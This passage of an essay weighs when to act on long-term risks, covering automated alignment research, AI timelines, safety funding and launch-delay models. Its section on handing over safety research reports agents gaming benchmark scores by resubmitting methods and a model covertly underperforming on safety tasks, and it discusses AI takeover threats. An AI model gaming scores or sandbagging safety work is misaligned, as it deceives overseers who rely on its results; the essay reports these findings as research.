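Early claims on resources might last as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that Russia's territory grew about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and that Russia remains powerful largely because of that land. They think something similar could happen in space, where the first settlers of a star system might be able to defend it easily. They estimate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's energy output. But Spain and Britain also had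 early advantages and lost most of their empires. The energy estimate shows only that the probes are physically possible, and it is far less certain that a star system would be easy to defend.

None of this shows that permanent lock-in is likely, but a ruler or institution doesn't have to last forever to stop the next few generations from dealing with a dangerous technology.

### Leaving problems to AI

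Waiting fifty years is one way to get better problem-solvers, but AI might provide them much sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that, on current trends, AI research effort would still be growing at least 25-fold a year when it matched total human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year.

Someone who expects this might choose to work only on AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. They might reason that if alignment fails, a superintelligent AI will take over and the other problems won't matter, and that if it succeeds, people can ask the AI to solve those problems.

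MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI will soon be able to discover drugs very quickly, additional searching by hand today helps only the patients who need treatment before then. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later, because they expect the technology to arrive late in the intelligence explosion, but they would like a few people to become experts now.

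Other problems may arise before any AI can solve them. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. By the time superintelligent AI existed, that group would control it and would have no reason to use it to restore the old balance of power.

The problem of a human seizure of power can't be left for later, even if the usurpers might soon lose that power to AI. AI that can do the work of a military superpower can probably do AI research too, so superintelligence might follow within months and take power from them. That is a good reason to worry about AI takeover as well.

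Even when a problem arrives late, the best chance to prepare for it may come early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, which may affect how many armed drones countries build later. Treaties also take years to negotiate. Presidents and chief executives often stay in their jobs for years, so today's choices partly determine who will be in charge when the problem arrives.

When technology speeds up, people's thinking doesn't keep pace. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, and at ten times the speed it would have lasted about 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

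Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to share power and wealth if it reaches superintelligence first. Suppose a country values its share of the world's resources at the square root of that share. An agreement that guarantees it 20% is then worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of getting everything is worth only 0.2, so a country with those odds should want to sign.

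Once a country has won, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and keeping 80% is worth about 0.89, so it no longer has a selfish reason to share. For the same reason, it may break an earlier promise to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard.

People can sometimes postpone a problem until they have better help. An international agreement could temporarily ban sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System, and people could later use AI to help decide how to divide the stars. They can also make AI advice useful sooner, for example by changing the rules that keep civil servants from using the best models for sensitive work.

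The case for acting early depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is. If a century of progress takes fifty years instead of ten, governments will have more time to learn from their mistakes, and they will lose fewer opportunities before help arrives.

### Handing over safety research

People might even leave part of alignment to AI. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work in very little time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI systems could do this research as well as the best human experts, people could get the same results much faster. AI agents are already good at some of this work.

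In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents at a time worked on one of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user who is wrong). For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes applying it to a small open model, and saw how the model scored.

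For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed on each benchmark. They combined these with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven improvement. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps scores about 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%.

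For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The methods they selected for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, according to an earlier version of the paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title makes a narrower claim that fits the evidence better.

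Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20%. The human figure appears to be an average, and at least one human idea closed more than half of the gap. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which partly rewards luck.

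In a further test, the model Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes each generation of AI can help align the next, but the test covered only the ten known failures.

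In all of these tasks, the agents could see from a score whether they were succeeding. Much safety research has no such score, so somebody has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make such judgments. Ten safety researchers rated 135 proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better.

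Other researchers agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time when Baig and colleagues let it reason at length, but only 48% at low effort. Every other model did about as well as someone guessing at random.

The human figure also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions, and Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only the clearest cases. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the time and resources to form a considered opinion. The test may therefore measure quick impressions more than good judgement, though funders often choose projects based on such impressions.

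Models also have trouble coming up with promising research ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with papers people published in 2026. The models found the right topics but rarely the approaches researchers later used. When experts rated the work without knowing which proposals came from AI, the AI proposals fell furthest behind the human papers on chance of success.

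Poor judgement is especially dangerous when people use AI research to decide whether the next AI is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that delegated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them. The forum version explains that the errors would be correlated because the agents share training data and methods. Suppose each of five safety checks has a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw. All five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases if the checks are independent, but in one case out of five if they share a blind spot.

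People also can't easily catch these errors by reading the agents' work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred batches of dense, technical changes. Researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression. Agents also sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* recounts OpenAI's finding that one of its models completed about 10% of the hidden requirements in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks presented as capabilities research.

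Once developers have good tests, they can therefore leave much of the search for fixes to AI. As frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, people still have to decide what those tests should measure. They also have to decide what would count as enough evidence to trust a new system. These decisions have to come first, because agents need a defined score before they can work on improving it.

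### Sorting a list of problems

The calculation about protective measures also gives a test for other problems. Let c be the cost of acting, L the loss if nobody does, p the chance that the danger is real, and q the chance that later people will solve the problem in time. If later people would pay the same cost, it is better to act now when:

c < p × [q × c + (1 − q) × L]

People can easily overestimate q. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the choice will still be open, a 90% chance that later people will try to solve the problem if it is, and a 75% chance that they will succeed if they try. Each probability seems high, but multiplying them gives a q of only about 61%. With the earlier numbers, waiting required a q of at least 64%, so the government should act now.

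To estimate q, the government needs a deadline. It should identify the event that would make the choice impossible, estimate when that event might happen, and subtract the time needed to prepare. If a dangerous technology may arrive in ten years and a treaty takes eight years to negotiate, negotiations have to start within two years.

Many problems have an urgent part and a part that can wait. The government can often do just enough now to keep the choice open, as long as the protection doesn't itself become permanent. The table applies the test to several problems, assuming that powerful AI may arrive soon.

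| Problem | What would close the choice | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The danger in the invented case | A catastrophe, with a 1 in 500 chance each year | Fit the partial remedy now and keep looking for the complete one |
| Use of AI to seize a country | A successful seizure of power | Set up safeguards now |
| Sharing the gains from superintelligence | One country gets clearly ahead | Negotiate now |
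| Dividing up other star systems | The first settlement probes leave | Agree on a temporary ban now and leave the division for later |
| Alignment failures that people can measure | Release of a dangerous model | Build good tests now and let AI search for fixes |
| Searching by hand for new drugs | Nothing permanent for future patients, though some people need treatment sooner | Concentrate on drugs that could help before AI takes over the search |
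| Deciding what the best future would be | Lock-in of one answer | Prevent lock-in now and leave the question open |

Some of these verdicts could change. If powerful AI turns out to be fifty years away, for example, searching for drugs by hand becomes much more valuable, and the negotiations about superintelligence become less urgent. The government should therefore record the event and date each verdict depends on, so that its successors can tell when to move a problem from one list to the other.

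## Dividing money and work between now and later

After the government in the invented case sorts its problems into urgent ones and ones that can wait, it still has to decide how much to spend on each. Money it spends on the partial remedy this year can't earn interest for its successors, and engineers who install the remedy can't spend the same year training other engineers. Charitable donors face this choice too, and they have worked out more of the theory than governments have.

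### Saving money for later

Patient philanthropists invest money meant for good causes so that somebody can spend it much later. MacAskill calculated that money invested at a real return of 5% grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, but this assumes that nobody steals the fund, seizes it or spends it on something else. If the yearly chance of losing the fund or its purpose is 2%, the fund has only a 1.8% chance (0.98^200) of lasting 200 years, and the expected sum from each $1 falls to about $300, which is still a large return.

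The rest of the world also gets richer while a fund grows. The fund's share of the world economy therefore matters more than the sum it holds if it has to buy things that become more expensive as the world gets richer, such as researchers' time or political influence. MacAskill calculates that if a fund's return is one percentage point above the growth of the world economy, its share becomes about seven times as large in 200 years. If there is also a 2% chance each year of losing the whole fund, the expected share falls to about an eighth of its starting level.

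Benjamin Franklin tested long-term investment in practice by leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia when he died in 1790. The cities were to lend the money at 5% to young married tradesmen who had finished an apprenticeship. He expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred years, by which time he expected it to have grown to £4,061,000, or about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day.

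By 1990 Boston had about $5 million and Philadelphia about $2 million, without allowing for inflation. Together that was about a fifth of what Franklin had expected, partly because apprenticeships declined as factories spread and fewer people qualified for the loans. Both funds lasted two centuries, which is impressive, but they make such funds look more durable than they usually are, because people forget the ones that vanished.

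What a patient donor should do also depends on other donors. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models two funders who want the same thing but differ in pure time preference. Each has a fixed sum and decides how fast to spend it. If they were buying things for themselves, a small difference in patience would make the more patient one spend only a little more slowly. But because each benefits from the other's spending on the common cause, the same small difference can lead them to spend in entirely separate periods. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything at first and the patient funder pays for everything afterwards.

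Suppose they start with equal sums, have time preferences of 4% and 1% a year, and get the same benefit from each doubling of spending. Trammell's formula for the date when the patient funder takes over then becomes:

handover = ln[1 + (4 ÷ 1) × e^(1/4 − 1)] ÷ 0.04 ≈ 27 years

If both funders had to commit to a plan at the start, the impatient funder's money would last about 40 years. When they can watch each other, the impatient funder spends faster because it knows the patient one will step in. Total spending drops by about half on the day the patient funder takes over, because that funder then spends only 1% of its fund each year.

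This explains why a patient donor might reasonably hold on to money while others spend. It also makes rules that force charitable funds to pay out a minimum each year very costly for some donors. Trammell finds that a patient funder that is small compared with the impatient ones would give up almost all of its budget to escape such a rule, because the rule makes it spend while the cause already has plenty of money. In 2021 two American senators proposed payout requirements for donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for later gifts to charity. These accounts then held almost $150 billion.

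Donors differ in patience. Trammell cites a survey of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Of the 377 respondents, 44% reported no pure time preference and 10% reported a rate of at least 5% a year. But the model leaves out the possibility of a deadline. If a catastrophe came in year 20 of the example, the patient funder would have contributed nothing.

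### Whether now is the time to spend

With a 5% return and a 2% yearly chance of loss, $1 saved for twenty years has an expected value of about $1.77. Spending it now is therefore better if today's best opportunities are at least 1.8 times as good as those in twenty years. If the money would otherwise be saved for 200 years, the threshold rises to about 300 times.

MacAskill doubts that today's opportunities are so exceptional. He measures a time's influence by the expected good people can do then by spending a given sum directly rather than investing it. Suppose a hundred trillion people are still to come. Before looking at any evidence, the chance that we are among the million most influential people is 1 in 100 million. Raising it to 1 in 10 would take evidence about ten million times more likely if we are that influential than if we aren't. For a clinical trial that just reaches the usual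 threshold for statistical significance, that ratio is about three. The arguments that we live at a decisive moment are informal, and he can't see how they could be millions of times stronger than a good trial.

He also thinks that people who conclude that theirs is the most important time in history should suspect a mistake in their reasoning. If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. In the third century BC, Li Si told the king of Qin that it was "the one moment in ten thousand ages" to unify China. Qin did unify China, but the dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later.

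MacAskill also argues that influence has been growing. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches and werewolves and knew almost nothing about the risks of extinction, so the world would have gained more if that person had passed money on to us instead of spending it. Even in 1970 a donor couldn't have known about nuclear winter, which scientists described only in the 1980s. If knowledge keeps growing, our successors should be able to spend money better than we can.

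MacAskill accepts that our time is unusual in some ways. Humanity lives on a single planet, and its economy is growing at a rate that can't last. After 10,000 years of 2% annual growth, the economy would produce 10^19 times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. Dangerous inventions are more likely in periods of rapid growth, so he thinks the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. He sees no strong reason to think they are alive now.

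Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that the argument from low odds addresses a different claim from the one Parfit and Ord make. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity will have an enormous future, whereas Parfit and Ord think the present is decisive because humanity may not survive it. On MacAskill's definition, someone who knew that we lived at the hinge of history would also know that extinction was not coming soon, and so would have no reason to prevent it.

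Let N be the number of people still to come, counting those alive now, in millions. If N is uncertain, the chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N over all the possibilities, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that today's 7.7 billion people are the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 ÷ 7,700, or 1 in 77,000, which is over a thousand times higher than 1 in 100 million.

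Raising the probability from there to 1 in 10 would still take evidence with a factor of about 8,600. Much of the extra probability comes from worlds that are about to end, where today's people rank so high only because nobody comes after them. But a patient donor can't ignore those worlds, because a fund for later generations would be worthless in them.

Mogensen also objects to the argument from growing influence. Suppose a sum of money could do 1 unit of good in 1600 and can do 10 today, whether the donor spends it or invests it. Spending and investing have both become ten times as effective, so today's donor has no more reason to invest than the donor in 1600 had. To support saving, MacAskill would have to compare spending with investing at each date.

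It is also unclear which activities count as investing. MacAskill counts using one's time to recruit altruists as investing, but seems to treat changing a society's values as direct spending. Mogensen can't find a principle that separates the two, because people who care mostly about the far future expect the benefits of nearly everything they do to come later.

The government in the invented case can avoid most of this dispute. If it postpones the partial remedy for a year, it earns 5% on the money but accepts an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, a 0.1% risk of most people dying amounts to a loss of about $1.27 trillion, counting only American lives. The interest would cover that loss only if the remedy cost more than about $25 trillion. Saving makes more sense for dangers that don't exist yet, or that nobody yet knows how to reduce.

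### Choosing when to do the work

People can't save their working hours for later, but they can use them to make later work more productive. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) sets out the main reasons for doing different kinds of work at different times.

The reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness, which means that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone could spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and then learn that the danger came from another kind of AI, that laws mattered more than technical research, or that companies would have done the work anyway. Ord thought that specific research in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. The history of AI since then supports his view, since engineers didn't invent the transformer, the design behind today's language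 models, until 2017.

Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. Ord calls one of them course setting, which means finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting its course before people build careers around the mistake. Another is self-improvement. A degree is more useful at 22 than at 60, and an organisation that learns to manage itself well benefits for as long as it lasts.

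The growth of a movement can have the largest effect. Ord suggests that an hour spent building a movement early on could lead to a hundred hours of work later. That would happen if the movement grew by 15% a year for 33 years. But growth slows once a movement has reached the people most likely to join, and Ord warns that growing too fast can change its values or make it collapse.

Some research also has to happen in order, because each stage depends on the one before. Ord calls this serial depth. If a solution needs five stages of two years each, it will take ten years however many people the government hires at the end. Ord was least sure about this factor, because examples from business suggested that a couple of years' head start is usually enough.

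Ord concluded that people worried about existential risk should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most of the specific research until later. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a danger is real or makes a field respectable enough to attract other researchers. The advice depended on having plenty of time, and Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey of 174 experts, in which the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers.

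Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that AI might come early, in which case only people already working on the problem could help. If it came late, many more people would have time to help. The paper compares work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years.

Cotton-Barratt assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so that each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra year of research then adds ten times as much to a total of 100 years as to a total of 1,000. This gives:

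value of early-scenario work ÷ value of late-scenario work = ratio of chances × ratio of usefulness × (total work if AI comes late ÷ total work if it comes early)

He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that today's work would be 1.5 times as useful if AI came early, and that ten times as much work would go into the problem if AI came late. Multiplying these three numbers gives about 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as extra work on the late one, even though early arrival was much less likely.

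The answer changes if today's work mainly attracts more work. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that each field grows exponentially, so raising the total done so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher from then on. The value of new work then depends on how much people have already done, because it is easier to add 1% to a small field than to a large one. The median estimate was that the late scenario had received three times as much work as the early one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives about 0.66, so work on the late scenario is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one.

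Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between these results and thinks they weakly support doing more for the early scenario. The estimates vary so much that the first model gives about 0.12 with the lowest ones and about 150 with the highest. The firmest conclusion is that neither scenario should be ignored. Cotton-Barratt also suspects that people will neglect early arrival because they hate looking silly. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event that has a 1% chance of happening will probably seem to have wasted that time.

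### When the forecast moves

Cotton-Barratt's early period runs until 2035. The median estimate of 0.22 implies about an 18% chance that AI arrives by then, assuming it arrives within 70 years. With the other estimates unchanged, early-scenario work comes out ahead in the first model once that chance is above about 6%, and in the growth model once it is above 25%. At even odds, the results are 15 and 3, so early-scenario work comes out ahead in both.

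The other estimates have changed too, because far more people work on AI safety now than in 2015. If the late scenario will receive only three times as much work as the early one, instead of ten times, the first model gives 1 × 1.5 × 3, or 4.5. This still favours early work, but less strongly.

The case for growing the movement is also weaker if the danger is closer. At 15% growth a year, a movement becomes a hundred times as large in 33 years but only 1.3 times as large in two. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem, since researchers can test the kind of AI system that may turn out to be dangerous.

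Forecasts have recently changed a lot. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

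Lifland and colleagues drew their main evidence from METR, a group that tests AI models. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then extended several trends and ran their own forecasting model with the new figure. Most of the resulting dates for the superhuman AI researcher fell between February 2027 and the middle of 2028.

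These forecasters have often changed their minds. In April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' dates had become only slightly earlier. Less than three months later, they moved them sharply. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, which forecast the fastest progress, had put the chance of the acceleration they now infer below 4%. The surprise is a good reason to expect AI sooner, but it also shows that the model can be badly wrong.

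Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted much of their data for commercial reasons. One of Anthropic's founders agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. METR would not be surprised by any overall speed between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate.

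Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does much worse on messy real work than on the tests behind such forecasts. Using data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI, Naam finds that the length of task AI can reliably complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had projected. But Naam has little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, so both could be right about the companies they studied.

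Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) offers a way to plan without settling when AI will transform the world. Experts disagree so much that Ord thinks nobody should be confident of a narrow range of dates. His own median estimate is 2038, with an 80% chance that such AI arrives between 3 and 100 years after the paper's publication. A policymaker who hears only the median might plan for 2038 and be unprepared if it arrives in 2029 or 2070.

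Ord recommends that governments prepare more for early arrival, just as a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as usual just because an eruption is unlikely. But he thinks people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting late arrival. By 2035 there could be different leading companies, a different balance of power between the United States and China, and strong public feeling about unemployment. Plans that depend on today's politicians and companies would be of little use then.

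Long projects can also be worth the risk that they finish too late. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, and gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of its expected value, and is a better choice than a project that has its effect at once if it would be more than 1.25 times as valuable. If the chance of AI arriving within five years were 75%, the book would have to be four times as valuable. Some long projects are that valuable, such as Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to charity. Over 10,000 people had joined 17 years later.

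METR's report came out after Ord's essay and should make early arrival seem more likely, but it doesn't remove the need for more than one plan. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it depends on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback.

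### How fast to spend a safety fund

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a model to estimate how quickly donors should spend money on AI safety. In the model, a single funder buys research and influence over AI developers, while unspent money grows. Success follows an S-shaped curve in which the first efforts achieve little, further work helps a lot, and eventually there is little left to gain.

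They concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year, while the actual rate was at most about 3%. If AI was likely to arrive around 2030 and safety was hard, the best rate for the rest of the decade was about 35%. The best rate was about 12% if AI was likely to arrive around 2040 and safety was of medium difficulty, and about 5% if AI was likely to arrive around 2050 and safety was hard. When safety was hard, then, funders should spend faster if AI was close and slower if it was far away, because a funder with more time could save until it had enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

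Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raised the chance of success by about 39% in relative terms for a problem of medium difficulty and arrival around 2030. For a hard problem and arrival around 2050, the gain was less than 2%. These figures depend on inputs that Cook and Corlouer guessed, including how quickly extra spending becomes less useful.

They also guessed that safety funding would grow by 20% a year at first. They named the FTX Foundation, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange, as one of the field's crucial funders. The exchange filed for bankruptcy eighteen days after they published. A donor who follows a schedule like theirs should allow for losing the money as well as running out of time.

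Donors now face a similar problem on a much larger scale. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (December 2025), Jenn recalled how the sudden wealth of 2022 had changed effective altruism just before FTX collapsed, and expected money from Anthropic's employees to raise the same questions again. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, published the same month, Kaufman argued for giving sooner because donations would go much further before the new money arrived. If a charity raises $1 million this year and $10 million next year, a gift of $100,000 adds 10% to its budget this year but only 1% next year.

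Kaufman recognised that the new money might never come. In September 2026, Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of funding still depended on two AI companies selling shares to the public. Anthropic did so in November. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price.

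Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so if Lifland and colleagues are right, much of the money will become available in the year it is most urgently needed. Spending it well takes time too. Kumar Garg, whose organisation connects donors with scientific projects, told KSL that charitable money is hard to use and that having it doesn't guarantee it will be used.

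The money could also shrink before anyone spends it. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that many safety funders have much of their wealth in AI. A commenter on the draft reported an AI model's estimate of 10% and thought the true figure was, if anything, higher. Another comment suggests that such a crash may not matter, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI progress had stalled. That is reasonable if a stall causes the crash. But if the shares fell because a government took over a company and continued its research, the danger would remain and funders would have less money to address it.

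### A sample budget

A foundation with $100 million to reduce the risks from powerful AI might trust Ord and the AI Futures Project about equally. It could then put the chance that powerful AI will arrive at 30% by the end of 2028, 40% in the ten years after that, and 30% later. If each doubling of work brings the same benefit, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, and the foundation is the only funder, it would divide its money in proportion to these chances.

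| When powerful AI arrives | Chance | Budget | What to pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 30% | $30 million | Tests of new models, protection against theft, emergency plans |
| 2029 to 2038 | 40% | $40 million | Longer research projects, preparation of treaties, training for officials |
| After 2038 | 30% | $30 million | $15 million to start new research fields and $15 million in reserve |

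The foundation should be able to spend the reserve quickly if it gets a clear warning. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a warning that let funders spend 10% of their money over six months raised the chance of success by 36% in relative terms.

Other donors' spending can completely change how a foundation should divide its money. Suppose other donors have already committed $400 million to early arrival, $350 million to the middle period and $150 million to late arrival. An extra dollar is worth most where the chance of arrival is highest relative to the money committed. In this case that is late arrival, even after the foundation adds its whole $100 million. A small funder should therefore fill the largest gap rather than copy the ideal division for the whole field.

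A foundation can spot some mistakes fairly quickly from its grant reports. If many of the projects meant to prepare for the technology arriving early won't finish until 2030, the foundation is spending less on that scenario than its accounts suggest. If AI companies keep publishing the same results a few months before its grantees do, it is paying for work that would have happened anyway. It is probably being too patient if it rejects excellent short projects while its reserve grows, or too hasty if it funds weak ones to meet a target. Its money for new research fields is wasted if the people trained with it do little except recruit others.

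Trustees should be able to name an event that would make them spend the reserve, because otherwise they may never spend it. If most of it is in AI shares, they should also ask whether a crash would remove the danger as well as the money.

The foundation also has to revise the chances as time passes. If 2029 begins without powerful AI, the chances of middle and late arrival are still in the ratio 40 to 30, so they rise to 57% and 43%. Without new evidence, it would be a mistake to move the original 30% forward by two years.

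## Setting the length of a delay

Safety research can make a technology less dangerous before anyone launches it, but other dangers continue during the research, so somebody has to decide how long to wait.

### When another year stops being worth it

Damon Binder published a minimal model of this choice in 2021, and Bostrom and Gan build on it. In it, P is the chance that launching the technology now would cause a catastrophe, λ is the yearly rate at which safety research lowers that chance, and m is the background hazard, which a successful launch would end.

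Waiting one more year lowers the launch risk by λ × P. It also adds a chance m of a catastrophe before the launch. That is an extra loss only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost of waiting is m × (1 − P). The gain and the cost are equal when:

P = m ÷ (m + λ)

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the launch risk is above this level. The table applies the rule to a launch risk that is 20% today and falls by 10% a year.

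| Background hazard per year | What it could represent | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Death of a person with 40 years left on average | 20% | None |
| 1% | A high risk of human extinction | 9% | About 8 years |
| 0.1% | A lower risk of human extinction | 1% | About 30 years |

These numbers are only illustrative, since estimates of the risk from superintelligence range from a few percent to near certainty. Every row assumes the same technology and research, but the resulting wait ranges from none to thirty years because the rows differ in whose death counts. Someone who dies during the wait loses everything a successful launch could have given them, while humanity as a whole loses its future only if everyone dies or something equally permanent happens.

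The best delay also depends on how long a person has left to live. Someone with ten years left has a yearly hazard of about 10% and should accept a launch risk of up to 50%. Someone with sixty years left should wait until the risk falls to about 14%, which takes three and a half years. Similarly, a government that thinks it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year would launch at a risk of 9%, even if the rest of the world would be safer waiting until the risk fell to 1%.

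In the invented case, the risk from the complete remedy falls from 10% to 5% over fifty years, or by about 1.4% a year. Under the rule, with a background hazard of 0.2% a year, the government should use the remedy once its risk is below about 13%, which it already is. If the government first fits the partial remedy, the hazard halves and the best wait is about 29 years. The chance of survival is then 90.6%, compared with 90.0% for using the complete remedy today. Waiting the full fifty years, two decades too long, lowers the chance only slightly, to 90.4%.

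The rule assumes that research lowers the risk at a steady rate. If λ is zero, waiting only adds danger, and anyone who will eventually launch should do so at once.

### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom's 97% threshold for launching superintelligence now instead of never is based only on the length of people's lives, but he also considers quality of life. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years but made life twice as good, the threshold would rise from 33% to 67%. In a discussion of his paper, Bostrom said he chose the 1,400-year life expectancy behind the 97% figure somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

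The rest of the paper asks when to launch. In the first timing model, people keep dying at today's rate, m, until the launch, and at a much lower rate, n, after a successful one. If r is the rate at which the launch risk falls, Bostrom's formula implies launching when:

P = (m − n) ÷ (m + r)

This is almost the same as Binder's rule, except that people can still die after a successful launch. The next table gives the delays the formula produces.

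| Launch risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |

Long waits make sense only when the danger starts high and falls slowly. If research is very fast, it soon removes most of the danger, and if it is very slow, too many people die before it helps. A short wait therefore doesn't mean that the launch is safe. People who have to wait end up launching at a risk of about 3% when the risk falls by 50% a year, 19% when it falls by 10% a year, and 69% when it falls by 1% a year.

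Bostrom then adds considerations that change the best launch date. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. A pure time preference of 3% a year lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries that success would bring count for less. But if life after success would be twice as good, the same time preference makes it best to launch at once, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

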